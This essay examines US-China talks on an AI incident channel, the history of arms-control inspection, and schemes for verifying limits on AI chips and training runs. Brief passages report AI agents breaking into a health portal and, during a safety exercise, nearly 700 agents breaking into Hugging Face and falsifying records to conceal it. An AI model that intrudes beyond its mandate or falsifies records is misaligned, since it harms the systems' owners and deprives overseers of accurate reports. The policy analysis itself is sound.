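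At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted there would have been any talks if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then introduce them worldwide. A Chinese official might interpret this as an invitation to accept American rules for as long as the United States stayed ahead.

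On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for twelve hours in Manhattan. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* quotes Bessent as wanting "an incident line" with constant communication. The next step would be to define procedures for serious threats, including AI agents that nobody could control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running software.

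After Xi's visit to the White House later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side, and they match almost word for word except in what they call the technology. The American statement uses "super intelligence", or SI, now the Trump administration's official name for all AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement still used "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident or notification was meant.

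Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help prevent misunderstanding and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

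Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement recorded this. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported soon after the meeting that the United States had not yet published its own account.

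Bessent also described the understanding in two different ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, the first version would forbid this and the second would allow it. Without a written text, each government can adopt the version that suits it, and neither can accuse the other of breaking an agreed rule.

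Both governments had confirmed that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December, there was no public confirmation that it had. Neither side had announced that the incident channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. The channel cannot prevent a false alarm until it is in operation, though private contacts may have gone further than the public record shows.

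The Taiwanese report also says that officials prepared the November round through the channels they use for trade talks. This gives the dialogue access to two powerful officials, Bessent and He, but it also means a trade dispute could halt the dialogue. China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

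### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese computers shuts down an American hospital. This might be an attack, or the agent might have gone beyond its instructions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose American officials think, before hearing from Chinese officials, that there is a 20% chance the Chinese government did it deliberately. Chinese officials find out about an accident and report it promptly 70% of the time, and they falsely report an attack as an accident 10% of the time.

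Of 100 such events, 20 are attacks, and the Chinese government sends a false report in 2 of them. The other 80 are accidents, and it sends an honest report in 56 of them. A report therefore lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 20% to about 3% (2 out of 58). But silence raises it to about 43% (18 out of 42), because an innocent government would probably have reported the accident. In 24 of those 42 silent cases, the Chinese government is innocent and hasn't heard from its own company. A badly run channel can make these cases more dangerous than they would be with no channel.

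So each country first needs a way to learn about its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, says that both governments would have to make large AI companies report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too slow for a crisis. The government of Australia, an American ally, did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health portals in June, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

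A company may also take time to work out what happened. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying the records. An official who passed on those records in good faith would have misled the other side.

The two governments also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, which is useful because officials who receive many trivial notices may overlook an important one. But to prevent false alarms, the governments need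 to report incidents that the other side could mistake for an attack. An agent that quietly entered a military network and damaged nothing could cause more suspicion than one that broke a shop's website. Triolo's trigger is therefore better for preventing false alarms, though it would still need a minimum level of seriousness.

A channel for AI would need people on duty who understand the systems, including engineers who can tell a software fault from an intrusion. It would also need regular practice, like the original hotline, whose operators exchange test messages every hour. Triolo thinks that existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could provide the staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The Norwegian rocket is a reason to rehearse how that would happen. Kitsch Liao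 of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials from both countries could write some together, which would also show them where their thresholds differ.

The last requirement is protection for sensitive information. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on it. A full report might reveal a flaw in a company's best model, or a weakness in a country's defences that the other side could use. Companies and spy agencies would then press officials to say nothing. A short notice could leave out the cause and still give the time, the systems affected and a way to stop the agent.

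Such details also make lying harder. An attacker can issue a bare denial as easily as an innocent government can, but if its false report includes working instructions for stopping the agent, the target can use them to stop the attack.

### Disclosures that a rival could read

Governments can also reassure each other indirectly by making companies disclose information that foreigners can read. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. His office said on 30 November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. If American and Chinese companies reported incidents in the same form, each government could compare the other's private messages with those reports. But the compact remains a proposal, and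 Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The American government prefers voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed at the White House in September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls, including monitoring to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

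A Chinese analyst could learn something from these audits if the auditors published their findings. If an auditor confirmed that a company had contained its agents, an American claim that an incident was an accident would be more believable. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published timetable does not promise that outsiders will see the reports. The audits concern safety, so they would reveal little about what the Pentagon does with the models. No Chinese company has signed, so an American analyst would learn nothing about China from the audits.

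### Groundwork, or talk without restraint?

Most people who favour these talks make only modest claims for them. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects dialogue to help each side understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China, saying "we need not agree on everything". Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* also quotes her warning of broad and complex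 disruption to computer networks, during which a quick explanation would be most useful.

The history partly supports this view. Stockholm built on Helsinki, and officers who had met every year under the Incidents at Sea Agreement knew whom to call. Neither navy trusted the other's intentions, but both wanted to avoid collisions. The United States and China similarly share an interest in not being blamed for the actions of an agent that neither controls.

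One objection to these talks is that governments can hold them instead of doing anything difficult. Nothing agreed so far would slow a training run, limit a military system or let anyone check whether a promise is being kept. Trump wants to leave the technology where it is, and Bessent told CNBC in November that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Talks could even do harm if leaders took each other's friendly words about human control as evidence of how the other side's armed forces behave.

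The sceptics are right not to expect restraint from an incident channel, but a working channel would still be worth having for accidents alone, and it would cost little. Its supporters have less reason to hope that it will calm the race. In the running example, the estimated chance of a secret sprint was 27% after a boom in data-centre construction. Prompt and honest notice of every runaway agent would barely change that estimate, because a government that was sprinting would have just as much reason to report its accidents as one that was not.

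## Why do rivals so rarely accept inspection, and when have they done so?

Rivals can use an incident channel to explain an accident, but they need some form of checking to confirm that the other side is keeping a promise not to build something. They seldom let each other check very closely. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Some of the agreements provide for extensive monitoring, while others rely on little more than each side's own reports.

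Coe and Vaynman find it as puzzling as war itself that rivals so rarely accept inspection. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who match each other's weapons often end up poorer with the same military balance as before. A state could calm fears of cheating by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because an inspector who can confirm that they are not arming will usually learn other things too.

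### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. In each period A offers B a better share of whatever they are disputing, on condition that B does not arm. If A catches B arming, the offer ends and the two go back to an arms race or a war. Without inspections, A has to rely on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can hold when

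δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Patience, or how much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | Value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war | 1 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of arming | 0.1 |
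| W − V | B's gain from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished | 6 or 10 |

For scale, the dispute is worth 1 in each period, which adds up to 20 over the whole future at this level of patience.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B a reward of at most S, because A would be better off with no deal than with a larger reward. B loses the reward if A catches it cheating or if it succeeds, since A would soon learn of a finished weapon.

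If the gain from arming is 6, A needs about a 44% chance of detecting an attempt in each period, and if the gain is 10, it needs about 88%. A more valuable deal is easier to police. If S were 2 instead of 1, the required chance would fall from 44% to about 16%. The formula also explains why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since one hidden bomb matters much less when both sides already have a hundred.

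The speed of B's progress also matters. If the chance of success per period doubled to 0.2 and the gain were 6, even certain detection would not be enough, because B would too often finish before A could respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and that B can make only modest progress in each. That assumption was reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but is less clearly so for AI if a project could make a decisive advance before a government could react.

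### Why inspections can fail as well

When A's own intelligence is too poor, it can ask B to admit inspectors, which raises the chance of detecting cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would lose by trying the deal, and both would save the cost of a race.

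But when A's inspectors visit B's missile base, they also see how B defends it. Some may be spies who recruit informants or choose targets. Access can therefore increase what A would gain from attacking B or outbuilding it. If A learns enough, it does better by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. B expects this and keeps the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

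In the example with a gain of 6, suppose that A could secure 14 of the total of 20 by fighting a B that had kept its secrets. B would get 5, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 1. The model's second condition then allows inspections to raise A's figure to at most about 14.5. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would raise it to 15, no deal is possible, because B would refuse thorough inspections and A would not trust weaker ones. In Coe and Vaynman's extension of the model, where both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

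The risk of exposing secrets depends on what else is near the thing to be inspected. Checking a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a few large plants, while checking a ban on assembling that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets to lose than one where the army runs the factories.

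Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but much of the spending was on the Cold War alone. The figure does not mean that the trade-off explains 40% of failures to agree.

### Battleships but not bombers

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspectors. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to inspect the number of ships and their guns. It accepted that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought they would notice a large one.

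Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Governments knew that inspectors could check such limits, because the Allies had imposed them on Germany after the First World War, but Britain would not accept inspectors itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that they might discover how far some British stocks of war material had fallen. France, which was counting on Britain's promise of help against Germany, might then stop believing it. American officials worried that inspections would let Japan learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

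The documents support the model well here, because officials gave the trade-off as their reason. Coe and Vaynman also looked for signs that governments had chosen to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones, but found that the negotiators never agreed on which were which. The naval limits were easy to monitor, but they still collapsed in the mid-1930s, after Japan and Germany decided they no longer wanted them.

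### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit some of the doubtful sites. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev often said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying. The United States asked for 20 in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to a chronology in Time.

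In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), explained some of the earlier numbers. The Americans had wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 of these a year, which meant 12 inspections, while American scientists estimated more, which could mean up to 20. In late 1962, Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that better instruments could reduce the number of inspections to around eight to ten. The Soviets claimed he had offered far fewer. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to tell him that Dean had never made it.

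Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the final numbers, three and seven, were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. A rough calculation supports him. If there were 60 unidentified events a year, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would have a 5% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have a 12% chance. If ten of the events were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 43% and 74%. Seven inspections were much better than three against a long series of tests, but neither number offered much protection against a single test, and seismologists could not say how much a country would gain from one.

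On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this outcome, though some Americans also had reasons to want underground testing to continue. In August the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests.

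### From the failed freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had doubts, because inspectors might learn how American warheads would get past Soviet defences. Eight years later, the two countries limited their long-range missile forces in SALT I without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the difference. Satellites could not count the missiles themselves, but they could see silos and submarines, which the agreement limited.

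*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a somewhat different explanation, in which changes in Soviet rockets mattered more than better cameras. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its spacecraft. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

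Both changes probably helped, but so did the growth of the Soviet arsenal. In 1964 the Soviet Union was well behind in numbers, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had largely caught up. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether better monitoring alone would have saved the freeze.

### A sensor at the factory gate

The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories, including those working on stealth technology and radar. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to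 see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was a particular problem because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked much alike from outside. Opening every container would have revealed the design of the SS-25. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that measured the second stage, which was enough to tell the missiles apart and revealed little else. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the risk acceptable.

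The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also keep a continuous watch at one factory gate. Vaynman and Volpe note that ending the inspections after a set period limited how much each side would learn about the other's forces. But it also removed a safeguard after 2001, when the inspections stopped. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

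The sensor was one reason for the agreement. Another was that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about how much inspectors could harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". His civilian colleagues decided that this would embarrass the army without endangering the country. Egel and Vaynman (2021) stress in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the trade-off depends on such perceptions. They also point out that the talks succeeded while the Soviet Union was violating an earlier treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk.

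Vaynman's book adds that doubt about a rival can sometimes make an agreement possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating, but new leaders in the rival country may make it unsure enough to try a deal with strict monitoring. This fits American thinking about Gorbachev in 1987, though he also wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had, which would have made one more likely anyway.

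### New START and what followed

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. An earlier treaty had assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. New START let inspectors check the actual number, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

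Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first year both used all 18, and they exchanged 1,800 notices about their forces. The two countries had together carried out 328 inspections when the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020, and the visits never resumed.

In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that the West had helped Ukraine attack the bases of Russia's long-range bombers and now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites. Putin had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, but the dispute was also a direct example of the transparency-security trade-off, because what an inspector learns about an air base is more dangerous when the inspector's government is arming a country that is attacking that base.

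Reports differ on how much Russia continued to share. TASS, the Russian state news agency, says the two countries kept exchanging notices of missile launches and major exercises. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* cites a CBS report that Russia stopped notifications. Russia probably stopped the treaty's routine notices but kept sending those required by older agreements. Without inspectors, the Americans could still count silos but had less evidence of how many warheads were inside them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

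In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States apparently never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called that day for a new and "modernized" treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations and, for the first time in decades, no legally binding limits on the two arsenals.

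### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. The United States had good reason not to rely on its own intelligence. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors.

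Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect himself. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his personal security, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger to him.

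Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose they had initially put the probability that Iraq was hiding weapons at 50%, and expected a guilty Iraq to block nine in ten palace visits. If they expected an innocent Iraq to block only one in ten, a blocked visit would raise the probability of guilt to 90%. If they expected an innocent but frightened Iraq to block eight in ten, it would raise the probability to only 53%.

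Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This goes further than the evidence. They point out that an American-led team established that Iraq had no such weapons, but that team searched the country under occupation, after the invasion. Iraq had readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they visited palaces and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded four months later. By then the American government wanted Saddam gone, so he could not expect compliance to keep him safe. The trade-off explains his obstruction in the 1990s much better than it explains the war.

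### Which technologies make inspection harder

Vaynman and Volpe asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 kinds of weapons technology, divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time, and rated each on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector will see.

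| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, such as warships and artillery. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements often needed intrusive inspections | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

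Some researchers use the term "dead zone" for cases where an inspector would need close access to tell what was forbidden, but that access would reveal too much. In the late 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

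Civilian and military nuclear technology are almost as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But an inspector who visits the plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

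Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every modern weapons technology, which is better than choosing cases that fit their argument. But the evidence is limited because they made the ratings themselves, from the same histories they used to explain the outcomes, and because only seven episodes are in the two extreme groups. Some failures to agree also have simpler explanations. Few governments have ever wanted to limit motor vehicles, for example. Vaynman and Volpe also say that technology is only one of several influences on whether states agree.

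### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke in secret

The one agreement in the dead zone is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value. A treaty can survive poor monitoring if the gain from cheating is small. With the numbers used earlier and only a 5% chance of detection per period, a deal holds if the gain from arming is below about 2.5.

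Soviet leaders apparently expected to gain more. Soon after signing, they expanded their biological weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what was being made inside, because, as Daley points out, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

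When anthrax escaped from the laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, it killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Americans suspected a violation but could not prove it. The Soviet Union had been cheating for more than 15 years before Western governments began to learn the true scale of its biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

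Even this discovery did not lead to inspections. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite. Talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley also mentions disputes over companies' secrets and export controls. Most members seem to have kept to the convention, so it may well have done some good, but the United States had given up its weapons with no reliable way of knowing that the Soviet Union had not.

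### Where AI might fall

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI, and they left out technologies that are only parts of weapons, such as microprocessors, so AI chips have no rating either. In their conclusion, they predict that military AI will fall in the dead zone, because the features that distinguish it from civilian AI are hidden in the software and because armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict how states use AI than to restrict the technology itself. The drawback is that a government can then respond only after the harm is done.

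An agreement could also limit something other than military AI. The table below applies Vaynman and Volpe's two questions to four possible targets. The answers are inferences from their scheme and not part of their data.

| What an agreement would limit | Could a rival tell permitted from forbidden? | What else might an inspector learn? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses of AI | Rarely, since one model can sort invoices or targets | War plans and weaknesses | Dead zone |
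| Trained models | Rarely, since model weights are easy to copy and hide | A company's most valuable secrets | Dead zone |
| Very large training runs | Partly, since they need a large site, but the same chips do other work | Training methods, and military work at the same site | Uncertain |
| The total number of advanced chips | More easily, since chips are physical objects that someone can count | How much computing power a country has, and where | Closest to warships |

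Daley places the computing power for frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology, because a large data centre is easy to see but may serve businesses, spies and soldiers. An inspector who checked how the owner had used the centre could learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

A cap on all advanced chips, the last row of the table, has an advantage over the other rows because nobody would need to check what the chips were for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the years between the world wars. Governments could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and spies could probably have checked that without inspectors, but no government would have accepted the damage to its economy. A low cap on chips would do the same kind of economic damage, and a high one would leave each country with plenty of chips for military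 projects.

Coe and Vaynman's formula also depends on how much a cheat would gain. If a secret project could win lasting dominance, detection would have to be early and nearly certain. If rivals could catch up within months, much weaker monitoring would be enough. So if Americans and Chinese disagree about how decisive AI will be, they will also disagree about how much inspection is needed, even if they agree on what the instruments can detect.

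An agreement on AI training would also need a tool that, like the sensor at Votkinsk, could detect forbidden work without revealing secret but permitted work in the same building.

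## How could an agreement on AI be verified?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must declare any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations before it starts and let the other country monitor it. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require a licence starting at this level, and a third would start monitoring at a thousandth of it. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days and 100,000 in three.

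*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers produced their declared models as they claim, that those models pass any tests the agreement requires, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large stock of hidden chips.

### From one chip's memory to a whole training run

Most later work on monitoring training runs builds on a scheme from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. A chip's built-in software would freeze the chip at random moments, copy the model weights in its memory, and compute a hash of the copy, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the weights could recompute the hash, but nobody could recover the weights from it. Inspectors would see only the hash, and the developer would keep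 the weights.

The developer would also keep a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash of a model's weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights. Shavit thinks a false transcript would be very hard to construct, because different data or settings would produce different weights. Inspectors could therefore expose a run that used thousands of chips by finding a hash on one of them.

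This means inspectors need to examine only a small sample. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and secretly spreads a run of about 10²⁵ operations over 30 days. Shavit cautiously assumes that the chips work at full speed, so the run would need only about 3,800 of them. If each of those chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will hold at least one snapshot by the end. A chip chosen at random from the country's 100,000 has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors who check 63 chips a month have a 90% chance of finding some. That comes to about 770 checks a year.

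The number of checks grows with the number of chips. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 checks a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, and checking them would take about 470 inspectors under the same assumptions. That would still be a small organisation for such an important task.

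The guarantee covers only training runs of at least twice the limit. Snapshots from before a run passes 10²⁵ operations can't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Chips used for training also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell the two apart, so some chips would have to be exempt. A government might also persuade its own chipmaker to build in a way around the logging, so inspectors would examine the chips for signs of tampering, at the data centre or at a neutral site.

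### Counting and locating the chips

Inspectors need a complete list from which to draw a sample. A chip register would provide one by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new chips and, if tracking failed, halt production. But China also makes AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, so it would have to open its factories to inspection.

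A location check can supplement a register of who should have each chip by showing roughly where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

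The location check cannot find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. It also proves nothing if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, because another machine could then reply in the chip's place. The US Congress may soon require location checks for exported chips. In early December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bill had not yet become law.

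Inspectors could also visit a site and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the register. A visit would reveal the site's layout and anything else in view. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but describe how inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers attached, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector can detect such copies by switching a chip on and having it sign a message.

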